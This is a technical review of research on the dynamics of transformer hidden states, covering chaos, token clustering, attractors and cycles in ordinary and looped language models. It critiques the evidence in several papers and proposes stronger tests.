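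Even in this loop, runs with positive exponents over a few hundred steps didn't always stay chaotic. Jones followed two samples of 192 apparently chaotic runs for up to 100,000 steps. Sixteen runs in one sample and 49 in the other settled into a cycle, some only after tens of thousands of steps. Jones also shows that close to greedy decoding, the loop can't be chaotic in regions where the gap between the top two logits stays above a fixed minimum. Ordinary generation is a different system because its context grows, so chaos in this loop isn't evidence of chaos there.

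Jaca and colleagues suggest measuring the number of tokens before the first fork in ordinary generation. Repeating this with perturbations of several sizes would help to show whether the effect on the logit gap grows before the fork or stays constant until a fork happens by chance. If the effect stays constant, making the perturbation ten times smaller makes a fork about ten times less likely at each token, so the typical wait is ten times as long. If the effect grows exponentially at a rate λ per token, the wait increases by only about ln(10)/λ tokens, which is 23 tokens for λ = 0.1.

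### Recurrence plots and dimension

Jaca and colleagues also used recurrence plots to look for chaos in the shape of individual token trajectories. A recurrence plot is a square grid with a dot at (i, j) if the hidden states at tokens i and j are close together. A diagonal line means a stretch of the trajectory follows an earlier stretch. They set the distance threshold for "close" so that 3% or 5% of the possible dots appeared.

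In the first layer, the dots were mostly isolated, as in a plot of random noise. The last layer had many short diagonal lines and some solid blocks. Jaca and colleagues compare these patterns to those of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos whose trajectory repeatedly comes close to its earlier path and then moves away.

But they also trace several patterns to the text. Numbered lists and repeated templates produced regular grids, and the blocks often matched changes of topic. A human-written text with repeated phrases and changing topics might look similar. Running the model on such texts would provide a baseline for how much of the structure comes from the text itself.

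Their other measure was the correlation dimension, which describes how the number of pairs of points within a given distance of each other grows as that distance increases. Doubling the distance doubles the number of pairs for points along a line, which has dimension 1, and quadruples it for points spread over a surface, which has dimension 2. Chaotic attractors often have a dimension that isn't a whole number.

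First-layer trajectories resembled random vectors, apart from repeated tokens. Last-layer trajectories appeared to have a much lower dimension than the 1,536-dimensional space containing them. The measured dimension depended on the distance measure, so Jaca and colleagues treat it only as a sign of structure.

The number of tokens also limits the dimension this method can find. Measuring a dimension D over a tenfold range of distances requires the number of close pairs to change by a factor of 10^D. A trajectory of 3,000 tokens has about 4.5 million pairs, so the highest dimension it can show over that range is about 6.7. The result is therefore bound to be low compared with 1,536, so comparing it with the result for random vectors is more informative. Neighbouring tokens with similar states also add close pairs, and leaving out pairs that are near each other in the text would reduce this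 effect.

When the researchers sampled tokens at random instead of using greedy decoding, the pattern in the last layer became less clear. They take this as further evidence of deterministic chaos under greedy decoding. But a row's hidden states depend on the text, not on how the model chose it, so the difference must come from the sampled texts.

### One vector is not the state

Jaca and colleagues found that distances between single hidden states were noisy and often failed to match differences in meaning. They conclude that the model's state is spread across its context and that a single vector is only a projection of it, which is why they averaged over 16 tokens. Their conclusion is consistent with treating the cache as the state. They compare a language model to a delay system, whose next state depends on a period of its past.

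During the quiet period before a fork, the distance between the newest hidden states may shrink, but the prompt's cached keys and values remain different for as long as they are in the cache. Every new token adds another pair of columns that may differ slightly. If we measure the distance between two caches by summing the squared differences of all their entries, that distance can never decrease while the context grows. The negative growth rate that Jaca and colleagues report before a fork therefore describes only the newest vectors, while the full state hasn't converged.

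## Testing for fixed points, attractors and cycles

A shrinking distance between two runs isn't enough to establish an attractor. Take a rule that halves the distance between a number and 10 at every step:

new x = 10 + 0.5 × (x − 10)

If x is 10, it stays there, so 10 is a fixed point. If x is pushed to 14, it moves to 12, 11, 10.5 and so on, so 10 is also an attractor. We can tell because the same rule applies at every step and there are enough steps to see x return toward 10. A single step from 14 to 12 would also fit a rule that subtracts 2 each time and never settles. The test for an attracting cycle is the same, except that the pushed state has to return to the cycle instead of a single point.

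Clusters in a plot don't show that these conditions hold. A coin-sorting machine forms perfect clusters by dropping each coin into the tube for its size, but a coin that someone moves to the wrong tube stays there. A recurrence plot doesn't show what would happen after a push either.

### Tokens as particles on a sphere

The best-known theoretical case for attractors across layers comes from Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers*. They treat tokens as particles that attract one another. Each token x_i is a point on a sphere, depth is a continuous time t, and the tokens move according to

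dx_i/dt = P_i (w_i1 x_1 + … + w_in x_n)

w_ij = e^(β x_i·x_j) / (e^(β x_i·x_1) + … + e^(β x_i·x_n))

The weights w_ij are those of softmax attention when the query, key and value matrices all equal the identity. P_i removes any movement that would take x_i off the sphere. Each token therefore moves along the sphere towards a weighted average of all the tokens, and a larger β gives more weight to similar ones.

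In three or more dimensions, all the tokens converge to a single point as t goes to infinity, for any β ≥ 0 and almost any starting arrangement. Geshkovski and colleagues credit this result to earlier work. They add that convergence is exponentially fast if there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, even with arbitrary constant query and key matrices.

The proof of the faster version starts from the fact that, with that many dimensions, random starting points almost surely lie on one side of some plane through the centre of the sphere. Let w be the direction perpendicular to that plane, pointing towards the tokens. Averaging can't move the token least far along w backwards, because every other token is at least as far along. The minimum position along w therefore never decreases, and it stops increasing only when all the tokens meet.

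In this model the merged state is an attractor, because a token pushed slightly away from the others rejoins them. The specific point where the tokens merge isn't an attractor, because if you move all the merged tokens to another point, they stay there.

The theorem uses depth as time and a whole row of the grid as the state. It describes columns approaching one another. If it held fully in a language model, the top row would contain the same vector at every position, and the model would make the same prediction after every word.

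How long this takes depends on β. With β = 0, the angle between two tokens that start at 90° shrinks to 40°, 15° and 6° after one, two and three units of time. With β = 9, it initially shrinks about 4,000 times more slowly, because each token gives almost all its weight to itself. In simulations with many tokens and a large β, several clusters form quickly and then take a very long time to merge.

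ALBERT, a BERT-type model, uses the same weights in every layer, so it meets one of the theorem's assumptions. Geshkovski and colleagues ran it on a paragraph from Wikipedia and found that the tokens became more similar through its 24 layers, and more similar still when they extended the model to 48. They tested only one paragraph and didn't perturb the hidden states, but they did keep applying the same layer past the model's normal depth.

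### Relaxing the assumptions

The theorem also assumes that every token can attend to every other, that the value matrix is the identity, that there are no feed-forward blocks and that depth is unlimited. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet, 2024) adds the causal mask that language models use, so the first token attends only to itself. With an identity value matrix, its update points straight out of the sphere, so it doesn't move. The second token moves towards the first, the third moves towards both, and eventually all of them converge to the first token's position, whatever the query and key matrices.

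Karagodin and colleagues seldom saw this final state in simulations. In one simulation with 200 tokens on a circle, seven clusters had formed by time 150 and were still there at time 500. Since a real model stops after a limited number of layers, they consider these long-lived clusters more relevant than the single point. They also conjecture that other value matrices lead to other final states, such as two groups at opposite points.

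Normalization also affects whether tokens converge. In *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding*, Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues (2025) studied constant attention weights without constraining tokens to a sphere. Suppose again that the query, key and value matrices are the identity and that all tokens start on one side of a plane through the origin. On the sphere, the tokens converge to one point. Without that constraint, according to their theorems, every token goes to infinity and no two tokens ever get closer. Both can be true because vectors can move apart while their directions align. A claim that tokens converge therefore has to specify whether it is about positions or directions.

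If the value matrix is minus the identity, all tokens shrink to zero instead. Pham and colleagues give more general conditions for this and study how positional encoding affects it. Absolute encoding adds a fixed vector p_i to each token x_i before attention. The sums x_i + p_i follow the original equation and shrink to zero, so each token converges to −p_i. Rotary encoding rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, which changes how each pair of tokens interacts and can prevent convergence. In a trained model without normalization or feed-forward blocks, the token vectors and the distances between them grew faster with rotary than with absolute encoding.

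Pham and colleagues also trained models whose attention weights met the conditions for convergence or divergence. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, test perplexity was 33.05 with the convergence constraint, 32.37 without a constraint and 32.07 with the divergence constraint (lower is better). They conclude that convergence harms performance, but they measured the shrinking only after removing normalization and feed-forward blocks, so the constraint may have hurt the full model in some other way.

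All these results keep the weights the same, or nearly the same, from layer to layer. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (Fedorov, Sander and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each layer its own random value matrix, as in an untrained model. In the limit of infinite depth, two tokens either merge or end up at opposite points of the sphere. With constant weights, the second outcome has probability zero.

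Feed-forward blocks can override attention. In *The Role of Feed-Forward Layers in Transformer Dynamics*, Maranzatto, Akkoc and Ulukus (2026) proved that a feed-forward block can steer almost any arrangement of tokens close to any chosen point if its push exceeds the largest factor by which the value matrix can stretch a vector. They also outlined an extension to several clusters. In deployed models, they found layers where parts of the feed-forward push exceeded this threshold and later layers where it fell below.

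Training can also make the tokens leave a cluster. Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026), in *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, trained only the feed-forward part of a simplified model, with a penalty on large weights. Attention can form a cluster without adding to this penalty, so the tokens gather in the early layers and stay together through the middle layers. Near the end, the feed-forward part can push them out to reduce the loss. They proved parts of this for a single training step and for the best possible weights. A deep model's output may therefore lie outside the cluster even if the model has an attracting one.

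### Ten rotations in Llama

A trained model with separate weights in each layer has to be tested directly. Fernando and Guitchounts recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B before the attention and feed-forward parts of each of its 32 layers, which gives 64 "sublayers". For the last token of each of 1,000 text samples, they plotted the value of each of the residual stream's 4,096 numbers, which they call units, against its rate of change across sublayers. They then added up how far each path turned.

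Units made an average of 10.74 full rotations. Shuffling the order of the layers, 1,000 times for each unit, reduced the average to about zero. The paper describes the rotations as characteristic of unstable periodic orbits, which are cycles that nearby paths move away from.

But any series that goes up and down rotates clockwise in a plot of slope against value. The path moves right in the upper half of the plot, where the slope is positive and the value is rising, and left in the lower half, where the value is falling. For example, a smooth wave with the values 0, 1, 0 and −1 has the slopes 1, 0, −1 and 0 at those points, so its path runs from the top through the right, the bottom and the left. A temperature record or a share price would also rotate.

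The shuffle controls for this only if the slopes are recomputed from the shuffled values, and Fernando and Guitchounts don't say whether they did that. If each value keeps its original slope and only the order of the points changes, the average number of rotations is zero for any series, even a perfect wave, because every random order is as likely as its reverse, which turns the path by the same amount in the other direction. If they had recomputed the slopes, the shuffled values would still have gone up and down. For 64 independent random values, the formula gives 11 to 15 rotations, depending on how the slope is computed. A result near zero therefore suggests that they didn't recompute the slopes, in which case the control doesn't rule out ordinary ups and downs.

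A more suitable baseline for a column is a random walk, in which each sublayer adds an independent step. The usual numerical slope is half the difference between the next value and the previous one. With this slope and normally distributed steps of the same typical size, the path turns by 90°/√2 = 63.6° at a time on average. There are 62 such turns in a series of 64 points, so the expected total is

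62 × 63.6° / 360° ≈ 11.0 rotations

This is almost the same as the measured 10.74. If the slope is taken as the step to the next value, the random walk gives about 8. Real steps also grow with depth, so the close match may be partly luck, but the count alone is not evidence of an orbit. A better control would shuffle a unit's steps, add them up in the new order and recompute the slopes.

Llama's layers can't have a periodic orbit in the strict sense because their weights differ. Even if the vectors after sublayers 10 and 30 were identical at every position, the trajectory would generally continue differently after each. A system whose rule changes can have a periodic orbit if the sequence of rules repeats, but Llama's sequence of 64 sublayers runs only once. Models that loop the same layers don't have this limitation. Fernando and Guitchounts also observed that the rotations often spiral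 outwards, so even the single units don't keep returning to the same values.

### Moving a state away from its path

In their other experiment, Fernando and Guitchounts did test what happens after changing the hidden state. They found the two directions in which the hidden states vary most and laid a grid of points, typically ten by ten, over the plane spanned by those directions. They replaced the model's state with the vector for each grid point in turn and followed it through the next 12 sublayers. The input text was always "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that."

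Paths moved at layers 7, 15 and 23 came back towards the original path most reliably, while those moved at layer 0 often ended far from it. These results fit attractor-like behaviour in the middle of the network better than in the "lower layers", where the paper's abstract places it. Moving the state at layer 31, the last one, had an even more drastic effect than at layer 0, but only one recorded sublayer follows it, so the path had little chance to return.

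A path can attract its neighbours even if the rule changes at every step, so the claim is meaningful for layers, but the evidence for it is still limited. Replacing a state with a grid point erases everything outside two of its 4,096 dimensions, so the test provides little evidence about small pushes in other directions. Jaca and colleagues did use small changes, and found that the differences stayed about the same through the middle layers of another model.

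A pushed path can also seem to return to the original path when it doesn't. Suppose the push is 10 units long and later layers move both paths another 100 units in the same direction. The paths are still 10 units apart, but in a plot of their full length they seem to have come together. If only the last position was pushed, attention to the unchanged earlier positions could supply much of this shared movement. It would help to divide the remaining distance between the paths by the size of the push. A ratio that falls towards zero over successive layers, for many prompts and push directions, would be good evidence of return.

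### Attractor basins in three small models

*Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* claims that related prompts converge into "attractor basins" in the middle and late layers. A basin is the set of starting states that lead to the same attractor. The paper tested GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-1.5B, using ten prompts each about animals, vehicles and emotions for this claim. At each layer, it computed

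convergence index = average distance between groups − average distance within groups

The vectors all had length one. The index was near zero in the early layers and peaked at 0.41 in GPT-2, 0.58 in TinyLlama and 0.53 in Qwen. With random group labels, the peak was only 0.02 or 0.03.

The random labels show that the groups are real, but not that group members move closer together, because the index also rises when the groups move apart. For example, if the distance within groups grows from 0.5 to 0.6 while the distance between them grows from 0.6 to 1.1, the index rises from 0.1 to 0.5 even though the members of each group have spread out. Reporting the two distances separately would show whether group members move closer together.

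The paper also reports that shuffling the layers removed the steady rise of the index. But the index at each layer depends only on the states in that layer, so shuffling just reorders the values and would remove the rise from any quantity that increases with depth. Other controls used untrained models and different projection methods. These controls can show that the grouping is learned and isn't an artefact of one projection method, but none of them tests whether a displaced state returns.

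The paper describes its findings as observational and recommends interventions as the next step. Its caption for a different result, about ambiguous words, attributes a number to "mock data", which is a reason to rerun the published code before relying on the figures.

One could test for a basin by moving the state for "cat" part of the way towards the vehicles at a middle layer and running the remaining layers. If "cat" is in a basin, the effect of a small move should fade, but a move past some boundary should send the state to the vehicles. Gurnee and colleagues' experiment with mixtures of two countries comes closer to this test, since mixed starting points ended up near one country or the other. It too covers a limited number of layers, so it can show that states sort into two groups but not what would happen if the process continued.

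### Paraphrasing a paraphrase

Repeated paraphrasing does have a rule that can act again. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked models to paraphrase a text, then to paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. If T_n is the text after round n and P is the model with its instructions, then

T_{n+1} = P(T_n)

The texts soon began to alternate between two similar versions. In one example about the US Senate, GPT-4o-mini wrote in round 7 that the filibuster "serves as a safeguard". In round 8 it wrote "acts as a protection", and in round 9 it returned to the sentence from round 7, except that "a majority" had become "a simple majority".

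Wang and colleagues measured this using edit distance, roughly the share of characters that must change to turn one text into another. Their periodicity score is one minus the average distance between texts two rounds apart. For English sentences, it ranged from 0.60 for Llama 3 70B to 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B, so the average distance was between 0.14 and 0.40. A direct paraphrase in one of their tests had a distance of 0.68. The texts return only approximately, since a strict cycle would score 1. A text that had stopped changing would also score 1, but when they compared all pairs of rounds, neighbouring rounds differed more than rounds two apart.

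The alternation persisted at higher sampling temperatures, with a random choice among four prompts each round, and with switching between four models. Demanding more variety in the prompt reduced the score from 0.80 to 0.67.

They also edited 5% of the text after every round. The score fell from 0.77 to 0.73 when they replaced words with synonyms, to 0.66 with random insertions and deletions, and to 0.62 when they swapped words. This is evidence of robustness, but the text has no chance to settle because it is edited after every round. Editing it once and then continuing the rounds without further edits would show whether it returns to the same two versions or settles into a new pair.

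The cycle may come largely from the task. A paraphrase has to differ from its input but keep the meaning, so if the model usually rewrites A as B, A is a good candidate for a paraphrase of B. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model the previous version, the period changed from two to three. This fits the explanation, since the new text then had to differ from two others. Including the previous version also changes the state, which becomes a pair of texts.

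### When the hidden states return as well

Wang and colleagues did not measure hidden states. In the basic experiment, only the text passes from one round to the next, so the text is the complete state. If an earlier text recurred exactly, the model would produce the same hidden states when given it with the same instructions, apart from rounding, so measuring them would add no information.

When a sentence returns only approximately, one could compare the hidden states for rounds 7 and 9 with those for other pairs of sentences that have the same meaning and are the same edit distance apart. If states two rounds apart were consistently closer than those of the other pairs, similar wording alone would not explain the return.

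Hidden states matter more when a model repeats itself within one continuous text, because the cache carries information from one repetition to the next. If a model keeps writing "the lazy dog sleeps", for example, the layer 20 states at successive occurrences of "dog" may become more and more alike. That could simply be a response to the repeated words.

One could test whether the hidden states return by themselves by adding a small vector at layer 10 during one repetition while keeping the text fixed. If the resulting difference at layer 20 shrinks over the following repetitions, the model's response to this text is stable. To test the loop itself, one could add the vector and then let the model generate freely. The vector should be large enough to change at least one word, because otherwise the text stays the same and this repeats the first test. If the cycle is attracting, both the original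 sequence of words and its hidden states would return.

Because the cache keeps growing, anyone claiming that a trajectory returns to an earlier state has to define that state as something of constant size, such as the hidden states at all layers for the last four tokens. They also need to observe enough repetitions to distinguish a return from a difference between states that is shrinking only temporarily.

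## Models that feed hidden states back into themselves

A *looped transformer* applies the same block of layers several times in one forward pass. Unlike an ordinary transformer, it uses the same weights at each step in depth, so it can have fixed points and cycles across depth in the strict sense. Models with *continuous thought* loop across tokens instead, using the top layer's hidden state at one position as the input at the next.

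### One map with a fixed input

Let s_i be the row of hidden states at all positions after i passes through the block, and let e be the embedded text. The rule is

s_{i+1} = R(e, s_i)

Neither R nor e changes between passes, so the system is autonomous for a given text. Its state is the set of hidden states at all positions, because attention inside R moves information between positions.

The simplest version has one number as its state and follows the rule new x = a·x + e. With e = 6 and a start at 0, the outcome depends on a:

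| a | First five values | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6, 9, 10.5, 11.25, 11.63 | Converges to 12 |
| −0.5 | 6, 3, 4.5, 3.75, 4.13 | Alternates around 4 and converges to it |
| −1 | 6, 0, 6, 0, 6 | Alternates forever |
| 1 | 6, 12, 18, 24, 30 | Drifts |
| 2 | 6, 18, 42, 90, 186 | Diverges |

When a = −1, starting at 1 gives 5, 1, 5, 1 instead, so the cycle between 6 and 0 is not an attractor. When a = 2, −6 is a fixed point, but every other starting value moves away from it.

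The input has to enter at every pass, which researchers call *input injection*. If e supplied only the starting value and the rule were new x = 0.5x, x would approach 0 for every text, and the final state would not depend on the question. With injection, the rule is new x = 0.5x + e, so x approaches 12 when e = 6 and 16 when e = 8.

When the state has many dimensions, the Jacobian replaces *a*. A small change near a fixed point dies out if the Jacobian's *spectral radius*, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is less than one. A negative eigenvalue makes the state alternate, and a pair of complex ones makes it rotate.

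A stronger condition, that the map shrinks the distance between any two states by at least a fixed factor, guarantees convergence from every starting state. *Energy-Entropy Regularization* (Lam, 2026) derives a sufficient condition of this kind for a single attention head. In one version, a bound that must stay below 1 includes the size of the attention pattern multiplied by the size of the value matrix. For 100 tokens, the pattern's size is 1 if every token attends equally to all of them, and 10 if each attends to only one. With a value matrix of size 0.5, the sharper pattern contributes 5 to the bound. Sharp attention therefore easily violates the condition, although the loop may still converge. The theorem also assumes that each pass replaces the state, whereas the model Lam trains adds to it.

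Some looped models make too few passes to show whether repeating a layer makes the hidden state converge. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 20 billion parameters that run each layer only twice before moving to the next.

### Fixed points, orbits and drifts

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped language model named Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers embed the text, a block of four layers loops, and two more layers produce the prediction. With 32 passes through the block, the text goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The loop starts from random noise, and the number of passes varied during training, averaging about 32. The training loss scores the predictions and has no term that encourages convergence.

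The researchers plotted the paths of selected tokens over many passes. Many settled at a fixed point. The "3" in a question about a three-egg omelette orbited, and the word "wrong" in another prompt drifted steadily in one direction. The researchers call this drift a slider and suggest that the model could use it to count passes.

They also measured each state's distance from the state after 128 passes, which they used to approximate the limit. This distance has to reach zero at pass 128 even if the path never converges. In the drifting example above, it would fall by 6 at every pass. If the path converges, the distance falls rapidly and then stays close to zero for many passes.

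Restarting the loop from other random states produced the same kinds of path for the same tokens. This is better evidence of attractors than a single plot, because the behaviour doesn't depend on one particular starting state.

Orbits and drifts turned out to be very rare. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) classified every token in a set of school mathematics questions. Without a system prompt, about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens failed to reach a fixed point. With the long system prompt that Geiping and colleagues had used for their orbit plots, 0.14% failed, and 2.8% of questions contained at least one such token. Replacing the prompt with padding of the same length gave 0.05%, so the prompt's length doesn't explain the whole increase.

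Blayney and colleagues count a token as settled if at least 90% of its states have a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more with the last one. That allows an angle of up to 18°, so a small orbit would count as a fixed point. They chose the thresholds by eye and warn that the exact figures depend on them, but orbits and drifts stayed rare under other settings.

### A fixed point that looks like a cycle

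A loop can be at a fixed point even though the hidden state changes at every layer. Suppose the block has two layers, one that adds 4 and then one that halves the result. If the state enters the block as 4, it becomes 8 and then 4 again, so it stays at 4 when measured once per pass but alternates between 8 and 4 when measured after every layer.

Blayney and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the whole block leaves a state unchanged, each layer's output is also the same at every pass. The layers' outputs can differ from one another, so the path through the block forms a constant cycle. This differs from Huginn's orbits, where the state still changes from one complete pass to the next. A paper that reports a cycle in a looped model therefore needs to specify whether the steps of the cycle are layers or passes.

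They compared four trained models, using 256 of the mathematics questions and up to 128 passes:

| Model | Input injection | Normalizes the state after each pass | Typical passes in training | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | Yes | Yes | 32 | Converges |
| Retrofitted Llama | Yes | No | 32 | Converges |
| Parcae 770M | Yes | No | 8 | Converges |
| Ouro 1.4B | No | Yes | 4 | Drifts |

Ouro's steps also became small, so small steps don't establish convergence. For example, the steps 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit.

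### Input injection and normalization

Only Ouro drifts, but the four models differ in too many ways to tell why, so Blayney and colleagues also looped 12-layer models with random weights. Every design was unstable without input injection. Adding it brought most designs to a fixed point, but Ouro's arrangement of normalization remained unstable.

In one design without injection, the hidden states kept getting longer, so each new step changed their direction less. This made them seem to converge when measured by cosine similarity. Adding a perpendicular step of length 1 to a vector of length 10 gives a cosine of 0.995 between the old and new vectors. For a vector of length 100, the same step gives 0.99995.

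In another experiment, they trained small Parcae models in which a single number sets how much of the state carries over from pass to pass, apart from what the layers add. Training used at most 16 passes. When the number was 0.25, predictions stayed equally good up to 128 passes. When it was 1, the states kept growing and predictions got worse beyond 16 passes. This is good evidence that stability helps a model use more passes than it had in training. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether settling at a fixed point helps or restricts reasoning.

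Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, explain how normalization can stabilize a loop. Theoretical work often proves convergence by finding an energy, a quantity that falls at every step. Realistic attention layers don't generally have a known energy, so Tomihari and Karakida study the Jacobian instead. In their main model the weights are shared: one attention layer acts repeatedly, with the input C injected each time:

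X_{i+1} = Norm(X_i + η(C + Attention(X_i)))

Here η is the step size. If the vectors have a length of at least R before normalization, the largest factor by which one pass can stretch a small change is at most

(g / R) × (1 + η × largest stretch by attention)

where g is the largest learned scale in the normalization. With g = 1, η = 1 and an attention layer that stretches changes up to threefold, the bound is 4/R. Vectors of length 5 give 0.8, so differences shrink at every pass. For vectors of length 2 the bound is 2, which guarantees nothing.

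Tomihari and Karakida also found that normalization reduces the complex eigenvalues responsible for oscillation, and that the best-performing models had a largest Lyapunov exponent close to zero. This exponent has its usual meaning here because the layer repeats. However, slow convergence, a steady drift and a closed orbit can all produce a value near zero. Their model also has no feed-forward block.

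Normalization can help the hidden state converge, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Among the trained models compared, retrofitted Llama and Parcae converge without normalizing the state itself, and Ouro drifts even though it normalizes the state.

### What a settled trajectory hides

Once a loop has settled, some common tests give the same result whatever the model did before. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* Suppose the state reaches a fixed point s* after τ passes, so every later pass returns s* again (R(e, s*) = s*). Skipping a later pass then changes nothing. The Jacobian, the attention patterns and any features computed from the state are also identical at every later pass, because they depend only on the state and the input. A skip test at pass 40 therefore can't distinguish a model that jumps straight to the answer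 from one that works it out over 30 passes.

One study trained 64 small looped models on two tasks with binary sequences: tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, and adding one to a binary number. All 64 were perfect on sequences of the lengths used in training, but their accuracy on longer ones ranged from 0% to 100%. In the 50 models with enough correct answers to test, skipping one pass through the loop never made a correct answer wrong. The Jacobians of neighbouring passes were similar in every model, and no similarity measure had a rank correlation above 0.32 in absolute value with accuracy on longer sequences.

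To look at the earlier passes, the researchers measured convergence time, the pass after which the decoded answer at a position no longer changes. This is the looped counterpart of the layer of commitment. They applied it to models that combine a sequence of permutations and give the running result at every position, like someone tracking the order of a few cards through repeated shuffles. The correct answers spread from left to right at a steady speed, which depended on the number of passes allowed in training:

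| Passes in training | Positions solved per pass |
|---|---|
| Two per position | 0.51 |
| One per position | 1.00 |
| One per two positions | 2.00 |
| One per four positions | 4.00 |

Here a step in depth does correspond to a step of an algorithm. The correspondence is visible only before the loop settles.

More passes can also reduce accuracy. Some models that normally used about 8 passes for sequences of 32 permutations got 69% of positions right with 8 passes, 97% with 16 and 78% with 48. So at least some of the correct answers were not at stable fixed points.

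In a patching experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the state at a position that the model had already solved. A model for a group of 60 permutations almost always repaired the state, and the remaining damage averaged 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Models for a group of 24 permutations kept the wrong value, with average damage of about 0.95. Both kinds of model can hold an answer steady, but only the first passes the test for an attractor, because it repairs the answer after a change.

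Measurements on a settled loop can sometimes predict accuracy on longer sequences. In one group of 16 models, the similarity between successive states had a rank correlation of −0.77 with that accuracy, because it separated models that were still computing from failed ones. In the other two groups, the correlation was close to zero. Whether the model finished computing at training length was a better predictor in all three groups, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.90. The models had at most about 25 million parameters and solved only algorithmic tasks, so whether large looped language models also process text at a steady speed remains an open question.

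### Does the oscillation do any work?

Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, studied oscillation in FPRM and HRM, two small looped models that solve puzzles such as Sudoku. Near a fixed point, they split the state's distance from that point into an oscillating part u and the rest, v:

next u = S u

next v = A v + B u

If S = −0.9 and A = 0.5, v on its own would shrink a thousandfold in 10 steps, while u would take 66. But B keeps feeding u's slowly decaying oscillation into v, so v, and therefore the whole state, takes about as long as u to shrink.

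To test this, Park and Rusch removed the oscillating part once, close to the fixed point, and let the original model continue. The Jacobian correctly predicted how the rest of the state responded and how much sooner it settled. The removal reduced the median settling time from 218 to 162 layer applications in FPRM and from 768 to 672 in HRM, without changing the answers. But the analysis includes only fixed points where the slowest part oscillates, so it doesn't show how common such delays are.

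When Park and Rusch halved the alternating part of every update before FPRM's answer had stabilized, accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points. A control that removed the same amount of movement in another direction lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, and halving the alternation after the answer had stabilized did not lower it. The early oscillation may therefore contribute to the solution, but the evidence is not strong, because the 95% confidence interval for the 5.9-point loss runs from 0.6 to 13.1 points and overlaps the control's. Park and Rusch also took the alternating direction from the preceding updates rather than from the Jacobian at the fixed point, so the early and late oscillations may not be the same.

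FPRM's slow part turns by a median of 179.7° per step, so it almost exactly reverses direction each time, while HRM's turns by only 3.9°. At 24 layer applications per step, 768 applications are 32 steps, in which HRM's slow part makes about a third of a turn. Its "spiral" therefore typically settles long before it completes a circle.

Park and Rusch also built a model, QRR, in which one kind of rotation of the hidden states can't affect the answer. The states may keep rotating after everything the output depends on has stopped changing. Such a trajectory has converged only if the rotation is ignored, as it is in QRR's stopping rule. On difficult Sudoku puzzles, QRR typically stopped after 27 steps, compared with 122 for FPRM.

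A model's hidden state can also settle when its answer is wrong. FPRM stops when its state is nearly stationary, and it stopped on every Sudoku puzzle in the test, but 8.9% of its answers were wrong. By contrast, *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) interprets fixed points as signs that reasoning is complete.

Some looped models have longer cycles. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) reports a trajectory with a period of three in TRM, another small puzzle solver. The paper checks whether the full state repeats rather than relying on a two-dimensional plot, where different states could look identical. But the cycle failed the paper's stability criterion, so the result doesn't show that it attracts nearby states.

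### Continuous thought

During ordinary generation, only the chosen token passes from the top of one column to the bottom of the next. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) introduces Coconut, a method that removes this restriction by giving the model the top vector from the previous position in place of a token's embedding. Training gradually replaces written reasoning steps with these vectors, called continuous thoughts, and the model then writes its answer in words.

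With X_t as the key-value cache after t positions, the rule becomes

X_{t+1} = φ(X_t, h[L,t])

h[L,t+1] = ψ(X_t, h[L,t])

In this mode, the model samples no tokens and receives no outside input. A tiny change to the top vector affects the next column directly, whereas in greedy decoding it has no effect unless it changes the token. Each thought can also extend a path through the network by L layers. The argument that rules out a positive Lyapunov exponent while the text stays fixed therefore doesn't apply. Chaos is possible, but this doesn't show that it occurs, and a short run of thoughts can't establish a long-run rate.

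As in ordinary generation, the state includes the cache as well as the top vector, because attention reads the question and all earlier thoughts from the cache.

Because the cache grows, repeating a thought also doesn't mean the model has reached a fixed point. Suppose the question occupies one position with value 1, every thought has value 0, and attention weights all positions equally. The attention output is 1/2 after one thought, 1/3 after two, and 1/4 after three. The same vector enters each time, but the output keeps changing because the cache holds more copies of it.

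Later methods differ in what they feed back. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares Coconut with CODI, which trains the hidden states to match those of a model that reasons in words. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes Soft Thinking, which feeds back a weighted average of vocabulary embeddings, much like the loop in which Jones found chaos. In SoftCoT, a separate assistant model supplies the thoughts, so the main model's hidden states don't form a loop.

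Huginn can combine both directions without extra training. Geiping and colleagues started the loop at each new token from the previous token's final state instead of from noise, which cut one or two passes on average. But if a loop settles at the same point from every start, the inherited state can speed up the computation but can't affect the result. Information from the previous token can then reach the new one only through the cache, as in an ordinary transformer.

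### Which findings apply to ordinary transformers

The fixed-point results across depth don't apply to an ordinary transformer, because its layers have different weights. Huginn's orbits therefore don't support the claim that the rotations in Llama's residual stream are periodic orbits. The argument about skipped passes also can't explain cases where an ordinary model works equally well without one of its layers.

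The stabilizing effect that Tomihari and Karakida describe doesn't transfer directly either. Their model normalizes the sum of the old state and the update, whereas most current language models normalize only the inputs to attention and the feed-forward block, so the old state passes to the next layer without being rescaled.

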